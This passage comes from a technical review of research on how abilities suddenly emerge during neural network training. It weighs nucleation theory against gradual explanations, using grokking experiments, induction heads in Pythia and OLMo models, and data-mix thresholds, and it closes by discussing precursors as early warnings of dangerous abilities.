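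However, Ersoy and Wiesner kept the batch size at 64, and their appendices contain no tests with other sizes. Changing only the learning rate is ambiguous because, as *Neural Thermodynamic Laws for Large Language Model Training* (2025) notes, it acts as both a temperature and a time scale. Even without a barrier, a network might need ten times as many steps at a tenth of the learning rate. A straight line fitted to those waiting times on the same plot would still have an R² of about 0.91. The measured waiting times fit a line more closely, which favours a barrier, but there are only five data points.

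The size of the barrier is also a problem. The slope of the line implies a barrier of 0.15, but Ersoy and Wiesner calculate only 0.003 along the lowest path. They attribute the difference to the shape of the landscape in the network's other directions. But in their formula the correction for this shape is proportional to temperature, so it shifts the line without changing its slope. An error in their temperature estimate could explain the gap, since it would rescale the fitted barrier by the same factor.

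It is also unclear whether the escape led to a better state. In the version of their loss formula that fits the measured transitions, learning the weaker correlation lowers the total loss only when the penalty strength is below about 0.30. They report running the trap experiment at 0.32, where learning it would not lower the loss under that formula.

### Waiting times and missing parts

Dong measured waiting times directly in small transformers trained on artificial tasks. In one task, some symbols in a sequence equal the sum, modulo 64, of the K symbols before them, and the network must learn this rule. Dong ran 60 seeds per setting and described the spread of waiting times with a shape parameter κ. The standard deviation is roughly the mean divided by √κ, so at κ = 220 it is about 7% of the mean. The memoryless waiting times of nucleation correspond to κ = 1.

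κ was about 220 at easy settings, and 1.2 and 1.3 at the two hardest settings. This contrast is somewhat exaggerated, because Dong subtracted a minimum delay before calculating the low values but not the high one. At hard settings, the wait also fell as the number of attention heads increased. The slope was −1.25 on logarithmic axes, so doubling the heads cut the wait by a factor of about 2.4, close to the factor of 2 expected if each head is a separate site. At easy settings, the number of heads made almost no difference.

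Dong later found that the summing task has a shortcut. When two neighbouring symbols both follow the rule, subtracting one sum from the other leaves

s_t = 2s_{t−1} − s_{t−K−1}

so the network can predict the next symbol from just two earlier ones, whatever the value of K. Tests on sequences where the shortcut fails showed that networks learned the true sum for K = 2 but relied on the shortcut for K = 3 and above. This explained why learning took 1,738 steps at K = 3 but only 962 at K = 6, when the theory predicted about 300,000.

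Dong withdrew the claim that the affected results measure how the barrier grows with K, including an estimate of how much each part adds to it. The findings on random waiting and the number of heads came from the same task, nominally at K = 3. They still describe how those networks learned, but not how a three-part circuit forms.

Dong ran a cleaner test on a parity task that has no such shortcut. The network first learned some of the relevant positions in stages, and Dong then measured how long it took to find the rest. With three parts left to learn, circuits of three, four and five parts took a median of 4,550, 6,225 and 5,412 steps, respectively. A five-part circuit with two parts in place took about as long as a three-part circuit with none in place.

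These medians differ by at most a factor of 1.37, but all three 95% confidence intervals span at least 1,275 to 8,050 steps, so the true medians could still differ severalfold. If they are in fact similar, that fits a search for the missing combination better than crystal-like growth, in which the size of the existing cluster affects the next step.

*Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (Barak, Edelman and colleagues, 2022) develops the rival explanation for parity tasks, that training steadily amplifies a faint signal. According to Dong's summary, this signal shrinks as n^(−(k−1)/2) when k of the n bits are relevant. Learning time grows roughly as n^k, as it would in a random search, so measuring how it increases with the number of relevant bits cannot distinguish the two explanations.

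The spread of waiting times can distinguish nucleation from steady amplification, because steady amplification makes learning times predictable. In earlier experiments, Dong found κ of about 80 with full batches and close to 1 with small ones. This suggests that both explanations can be right, depending on the batch size, and that the random waits come mainly from SGD noise and not from differences in starting weights.

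### Relevant data and persistence

To test whether waiting times depend steeply on the share of relevant data, Dong diluted the target task with other material. Random filler had no effect, even at eightfold dilution. When the filler was 24 copying tasks, too many for the network to finish learning, waits grew faster and faster as the relevant share fell. At the steepest point, halving the share roughly tripled the wait. Waiting times therefore seem to depend on how strongly the relevant data compete with other tasks for the network's updates, not on their share of the text. The effect is also mild compared with the water-vapour example.

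Dong also tested for hysteresis, in which a finished circuit survives on a smaller share of relevant data than it needs to form. Dong trained circuits with a 25% share, then reduced the share and continued training. All eight circuits survived at 2%, five at 0.5%, two at 0.1% and none at zero. In networks that started without the circuit, formation became erratic at 0.5%. Some runs took 4,000 to 7,000 steps and others more than 80,000, and one circuit formed and then dissolved. Formation and survival thus began to fail at about the same share, whereas nucleation predicts a range in which existing circuits survive but new ones almost never form.

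### The dispute over temperature

Nanda and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues both observed grokking with full batches, so it does not require SGD noise. Researchers disagree about whether noise acts as a temperature when it does affect the delay. Ersoy and Wiesner's straight line suggests that it does, at least in a small linear network.

Dong disagrees, using a stricter definition under which noise must be as uniform and constant as thermal motion. Dong tested six training settings, including the learning rate, the batch size and dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, and none met this definition. The strength of SGD noise differed by a factor of 2.5 between the plateau and the state with a finished circuit. After correcting for the learning rate's effect on speed, Dong found that raising the rate did not help the network cross the barrier and made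 learning steadily worse.

Ziyin, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Thermodynamic Irreversibility of Training Algorithms*, explain why treating the learning rate as a temperature can mislead. Gradient descent with finite steps approximately minimises

L + (η/4)‖∇L‖²

where L is the loss and ∇L its gradient. The second term steers the network towards regions with small gradients, and a higher learning rate strengthens this pull. In one experiment, they trained two models for 1,000 steps and then changed the learning rate fivefold. In a simple linear model with a single minimum, the higher rate produced larger fluctuations, as a higher temperature would. In a two-layer transformer, it produced smaller ones.

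These results don't directly contradict Ersoy and Wiesner. Noise that doesn't meet Dong's definition could still produce something close to an Arrhenius law in one small network, where the strength of the noise along the escape route may matter most.

Dong also created an artificial temperature by adding equally strong random noise to every weight at each step. Two-part circuits formed fastest without noise, but nominally three-part circuits formed 23–41% faster at an intermediate noise level. This would be expected if noise helps networks cross a high barrier but damages the circuit when it is too strong. Finished circuits survived noise that prevented new ones from forming, then failed abruptly at a higher level. This is clearer hysteresis than in the data-dilution tests, but it depends on noise that ordinary training lacks. The experiments also seem to use the summing task, so the part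 counts are doubtful.

Varying the batch size in Ersoy and Wiesner's trap could help settle the dispute. Repeats would differ only in the order of the batches. If η/B is a temperature, doubling the batch size at a fixed learning rate should double the exponent in the escape time, so a barrier that had lengthened the wait 20-fold would lengthen it 400-fold. If the learning rate only sets the speed, the number of steps to escape should hardly change. Doubling both the batch size and the learning rate should halve the number of steps under either interpretation. Further runs could use full batches plus artificial noise with the same total strength as the SGD noise, spread equally over all directions. Matching escape times would support the temperature interpretation, while a large difference would show that the direction of SGD noise matters too.

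## Evidence from language models

### Sudden abilities and harsh metrics

In 2022, Wei and colleagues reported that some abilities of language models stayed at chance level as models grew, then improved rapidly past a certain size. *Scaling Trends for Multi-Hop Contextual Reasoning in Mid-Scale Language Models* (2026) lists multi-digit arithmetic, word unscrambling and answering questions in Persian among their examples. Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that the scoring could create such jumps. Language models read and write tokens, which are words and word fragments. Suppose an answer is ten tokens long and counts as correct only if every token is right. A model that gets each token right half the time scores 0.1%. At 80% per token it scores 11%, and at 95% it scores 60%. As the model's accuracy per token improves steadily, its score stays near zero for a long time and then climbs.

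*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still presents the dispute as open. *Understanding AI from the Inside* concludes that the choice of metric explains some but not all of the reported jumps, because researchers have also found sharp changes in continuous measures and inside networks during single training runs.

Chance can also make scaling curves look abrupt. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) describes small models that learned addition and were then tested on longer problems than they had trained on. At many sizes, the models fell into a group that did well and a group that did badly, depending on the random seed. One choice of seeds gave a smooth curve across sizes and another gave a jump. Nucleation theory predicts this pattern near a threshold, but any process in which the starting weights determine which of two outcomes occurs would also produce it.

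Examining a circuit directly avoids part of the problem. The best-studied example is the induction head, an attention head that continues a repeated sequence by retrieving what followed the current token earlier in the text. It relies on a previous-token head in an earlier layer, which marks each position with the token before it. The induction head then attends to a position whose mark matches the current token and copies the token there. Researchers test for this by repeating a random sequence in the model's input and measuring how strongly the head attends to the correct earlier position.

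Unlike accuracy, that score has no right-or-wrong cutoff. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025) point out in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* that a model can learn a lot without improving its accuracy, for example by moving the right token from last place among 50,257 candidates to second. When a head is said to arrive is still somewhat arbitrary, because it depends on the chosen threshold and on which checkpoints the developers saved.

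### A clock for induction heads

Dong tracked both heads through the public checkpoints of Pythia and OLMo, another open family of language models, and defined each head's arrival as the step when its score first passed 0.5. In five Pythia models, the induction head arrived at 1.24 times the step when the previous-token head arrived. Dong then used this ratio, without refitting it, to predict when the induction head would arrive in six other Pythia models. All six predictions fell within the 25% margin set in advance, with a median error of 5%. A version that used only one attention reading, at step 512 of 143,000, had a median error of 12.8%.

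This was a genuine forecast but probably an easy one. Five of the six models were variants trained on a deduplicated version of the same text. Aoyama and colleagues found that the number of steps before induction heads begin to form depends on the batch size B and the context size C (the number of tokens in each training sequence), but not detectably on the size of the model:

U = e^13.26 / (B^0.37 C^0.62)

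Every Pythia model trains on 1,024 sequences of 2,048 tokens per step, so the formula gives about 390 steps for all of them. Dong's threshold falls later in the rise, but the same reasoning applies. Dong compared the clock with predictions from 200 random heads, which were off by 42.5%. A baseline that is harder to beat would predict, without using a precursor, that each new Pythia model learns induction at the same step as the others.

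The checkpoints are also coarse. Pythia's developers saved one at step 512, one at step 1,000 and then one every thousand steps. Dong estimates that induction appears at roughly step 800 in the 410M and 1B models, which would place the previous-token head at about step 640. Both would then fall between the checkpoints at steps 512 and 1,000, so the ratio of their timings depends on interpolation. Dong tried six combinations of threshold and interpolation method, and the median error ranged from 4.4% to 13%.

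For OLMo-1B, Dong reports a ratio of 1.244, almost identical to Pythia's. But according to Aoyama and colleagues, OLMo's first checkpoint comes after 4 billion tokens, when induction heads have probably already formed. Unless Dong used a release with earlier checkpoints, it is unclear how Dong could have measured the ratio.

Even if the ratio is right, nucleation is not needed to explain it. In Dong's rate law, a factor of 1.24 corresponds to a barrier of only about 0.2, which about 80% of attempts would cross. A fixed sequence of stages could explain the stable ratio just as well. *Stagewise Development in Neural Networks* describes a small language model that learned pairs of tokens, then longer phrases, then formed previous-token heads and then completed the induction circuit. If each stage prepares the next and the training settings determine the overall pace, the ratio would be stable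 without any barrier.

The clock's precision supports the fixed sequence. If the final step were a memoryless wait, lasting on average 24% as long as the previous-token head took to arrive, individual waits would vary widely. Predicting the total time as 1.24 times the head's arrival time would then miss by a median of about 13%. Dong's error was only 5%, although with six models the difference could be luck. In networks trained from random weights, Dong also found a correlation of 0.89 between the lengths of successive stages, which would be expected if the stages shared a pace but not if they were independent random waits.

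Dong replies that the small joint step left after the easier stages can control the timing of the whole process, as a slow step does in a chemical reaction. This is consistent with the low barrier, but timing data cannot confirm it. Supporting it would require evidence that partial circuits are worthless.

### Whether partial circuits help

Dong removed single attention heads from Pythia models of three sizes, shortly after each of seven abilities had appeared, including copying, counting and making verbs agree with their subjects. If an ability needed K heads and each contributed equally, removing one should leave 1 − 1/K of the ability, which is 50% for two heads and 83% for six. In the 32 cases where Dong found at least two necessary heads, removing one left a median of 17% of the ability, and all 32 results were below the prediction. Removing a random head that the ability did not need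 left it intact.

The result is less surprising than it looks because Dong counts a head as a part only if the ability depends on it, which excludes heads whose removal did little damage. The 32 cases also include several checkpoints of the same models, so they are not independent.

More importantly, removing a part from a finished circuit doesn't show how the circuit formed. An arch collapses if it loses one stone, but builders still put it up stone by stone, with scaffolding. The previous-token head may have formed early because it helped with something else, and the induction head could then have developed gradually by using it. A more direct test would add part of a circuit to a network that lacks it and measure whether the loss falls.

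### Thresholds in the data mix

Dong also varied the share of relevant data in language models, taking 70M-parameter Pythia networks that lacked induction and training them on ordinary text mixed with passages of repeated tokens. At shares of 26% or less, induction formed in none of 12 runs. At 28%, it formed in four of five. Above the threshold, induction took about 1,400 steps to form at a 30% share and 470 at 50%. A batch eight times larger did not help at 20%, even though it gave the network eight times as many repeated passages.

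The 26% figure is specific to this setup. Pythia's original training produced induction heads from ordinary text, and Dong notes that the experiments used far fewer tokens per step than that training did. The runs also had a fixed length, so they cannot distinguish a rate of zero from a very low one. Dong expects much longer runs below the threshold to show circuits that form briefly and then dissolve.

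Aoyama and colleagues also found a threshold, but a single share of relevant data doesn't describe it. They varied how often a token recurred in a sequence and how reliably the same token followed it both times. When a token recurred at 10% of positions, induction heads formed if the continuation repeated at least 30% of the time. When the continuation repeated only 10% of the time, the heads never formed, however often tokens recurred, even though such text can contain three times as many repeated pairs as text with 10% recurrence and 30% repetition. In natural text, more repetition made the heads grow faster once they had started but did not significantly change when they started. Nucleation theory predicts that more repetition leads to an earlier start. The trend was in that direction, so the effect may have been too small to detect with so few settings.

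*Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition* (Gu, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) explains thresholds in the data mix without nucleation. The researchers mixed invented biographies into web text and tested whether models could recall the facts in them. A 70M model recalled almost nothing when biographies made up 25% of the mix or less, and its recall improved steadily above 30%. At 20%, it recalled almost nothing even after seeing each biography about 3,000 times.

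Gu and colleagues propose that a model allocates its limited capacity where it reduces the overall loss most. If biographies are rare, storing one more fact helps less than modelling web text slightly better, so the best allocation leaves biographies out. Above a certain share of biographies in the training data, or a certain model size, storing them becomes worthwhile and the best allocation changes abruptly. The theory predicts that the minimum frequency at which a fact is learned falls as model size to the power of about −1.28, and Gu and colleagues measured −1.15. Dong's threshold for induction falls only as model size to the power −0.26. The two exponents are not directly comparable, because thousands of facts can fill a model's capacity, while one induction circuit uses very little of it.

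The threshold and the failure of extra training don't distinguish between the capacity and nucleation explanations. Gu and colleagues found that the number of training steps needed near the threshold grew exponentially or faster as the share of biographies fell, and classical nucleation would also give a very steep rise. If capacity explains the threshold, a well-trained model's knowledge should depend only on its size and current data, so facts learned from a rich mix should fade once their share drops below the threshold. Nucleation instead predicts hysteresis, meaning the model could retain those facts below the threshold. Dong's data-dilution tests on small networks showed little sign of hysteresis, which fits the capacity explanation better.

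### When attention heads are taken

In another experiment, Dong found that a model's training history affected whether and how quickly induction formed. Dong trained 70M-parameter models on plain text for varying lengths of time before adding the repeated passages. With no delay, induction formed after about 500 steps, and with a delay of 600 or 1,200 steps it took about 1,100. After 3,600 steps of plain text, it did not form in the next 4,400. The validation loss (the error on text kept out of training) fell smoothly throughout, so a developer watching only the loss would not have noticed these differences.

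Dong then reset different weights in these models. An attention head's query and key weights determine which positions it attends to, while its value and output weights determine what it passes on. Resetting the query and key weights restored the ability to learn induction in six of six models, while resetting the value and output weights restored it in none of six, the same as no reset. Dong concludes that the heads had already settled into other patterns, leaving no free sites for nucleation. Increasing the share of relevant data could also restore the ability, but only when that data made up about 71% of the mix.

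A capacity limit alone would not explain why one kind of reset worked and the other did not, since neither changed the model's size. But the resets don't show that the free heads acted as nucleation sites, because a head that concentrates its attention on a few positions may be slow to retrain even if no rare event is needed. Dong's grafting experiment is better evidence for nucleation sites. Adding fresh heads in both layers allowed induction to form, with a success rate of about 15% per pair, while adding them in only one layer failed in all six attempts.

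Other experiments also point to attention as the bottleneck but suggest that it develops gradually. Gopalani and Hu (2025), in *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?*, trained a one-layer network with a single attention head to add neighbouring numbers. The loss stayed flat and then fell suddenly, but the share of attention on the correct positions rose during the plateau. Multiplying the attention on those positions by ten shortened the plateau, and reducing it had the opposite effect. Starting with the query and key weights from the end of training almost eliminated the plateau. The network therefore seems to have been learning steadily, as in the grokking experiments of Nanda and colleagues. If the plateau had been a wait for nucleation, attention should have fluctuated without lasting progress until a seed survived.

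### Random or predictable timing

*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen et al., 2026) provides the best evidence for random timing in language models. Baherwani and colleagues compared ten training runs at each of five Pythia sizes, from 14M to 410M parameters, and recorded when each model first completed a repeated sequence correctly. The timing varied widely between runs. All ten runs at both 160M and 410M learned the task, but some of the smaller models never did, and larger models learned it earlier on average. The probability of the correct token jumped between neighbouring checkpoints, so the jump was not an artefact of the metric. When they copied the attention patterns of up to 16 heads from the later checkpoint into the earlier one, the earlier one immediately gained most of the ability.

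In separate experiments on artificial tasks, networks with more heads learned better, which Baherwani and colleagues attribute to each head searching independently. This result matches nucleation theory's prediction about the number of sites, but a blind parallel search would produce it too. The copied patterns were already complete, so they don't reveal a critical size, and ten runs are too few to establish that waiting times are exponentially distributed.

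Aoyama and colleagues found that the time at which induction heads formed varied little across three seeds and did not depend on model size between 50M and 7B parameters. Larger models usually have more heads, so if the formation rate were proportional to the number of sites, induction heads should have formed sooner in them. This result may be compatible with that of Baherwani and colleagues, who recorded when the model answered one particular prompt correctly, while Aoyama and colleagues recorded when attention began to change. A circuit could start forming at a consistent time even if its first success on a given prompt varies.

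The effect of batch size is harder to reconcile with nucleation driven by SGD noise. At a fixed learning rate, a larger batch means less noise, so a noise-driven escape should take longer. Aoyama and colleagues found that induction heads formed in about 23% fewer steps when the batch size doubled, and Dong's measurements imply a reduction of about 20%. Less noisy updates seem to help induction heads form, as would be expected if they developed from a steadily growing signal.

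In *Phase Transitions in Attention*, Lavie, Fischer and colleagues (2026) derive a first-order transition for the previous-token head, which they call a copy head. In their theory, standard attention jumps from weighting all positions equally to focusing on the previous token once the training set passes a certain size, about 300 sequences in their main example. Linear attention, a simplified version, changes more gradually. They conclude that the jump in standard attention comes with "no precursor signal".

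Like Rubin and colleagues' model, this theory predicts which state the data favour but not how long training takes to reach it. Nucleation theory would also predict that some networks stay stuck in the old state just past the transition, but all of Lavie and colleagues' standard-attention networks reached the favoured state. Linear attention does not guarantee gradual learning over time, since Gopalani and Hu used it in the network whose loss fell suddenly.

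Dong's results don't really conflict with those of Baherwani and colleagues or Lavie and colleagues, although Dong presents the clock as a counterexample to both. Arrival times can vary from run to run and still be predictable within a run once the precursor appears. Dong's precursor is the previous-token head, which is the copy head that Lavie and colleagues studied. Its own arrival could be unpredictable even if it can be used to predict when the induction head will arrive.

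### Early warning of dangerous abilities

Ganguli and colleagues argued in 2022 that dangerous abilities might appear suddenly as models grow. A reliable precursor would let developers anticipate such an ability while ordinary tests still showed no sign of it. They could then test more often, prepare safeguards or change the training data.

The existing clock gives very little time for this, because at the steps estimated above, the previous-token head precedes induction by only about 150 steps, or a tenth of a percent of Pythia's training. Induction gives a longer warning of a more complex ability, learning which label goes with which item from a few examples in the prompt. In Dong's measurements, that ability appeared at about step 3,900 in the 410M model, roughly five times as late as induction. But it didn't appear until about step 12,400 in the 160M model, and it never appeared in the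 70M model. Induction was therefore a sign that the ability might appear, but it did not reliably predict when or whether it would.

The evidence is also thin. Dong is an independent researcher working alone, and no independent group appears to have replicated the results. The experiments cover models of up to 1.4B parameters, often with only two to five runs per condition. Dong forecast only the timing of induction, and four attempts to show that a stronger precursor speeds up the ability were inconclusive. In the data-mix interventions, no model learned to work out which person in a sentence receives something, one of the more complex abilities in the study.

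For a dangerous ability, researchers would first have to identify the circuit and its precursor, and so far they have mostly done this in models that already have the ability. They could identify the precursor in a smaller or older model and look for it in a new one, but this would work only if the ability developed from the same parts in both models. *When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (2026) notes that earlier studies found different circuits for the same task in models of different designs and sizes.
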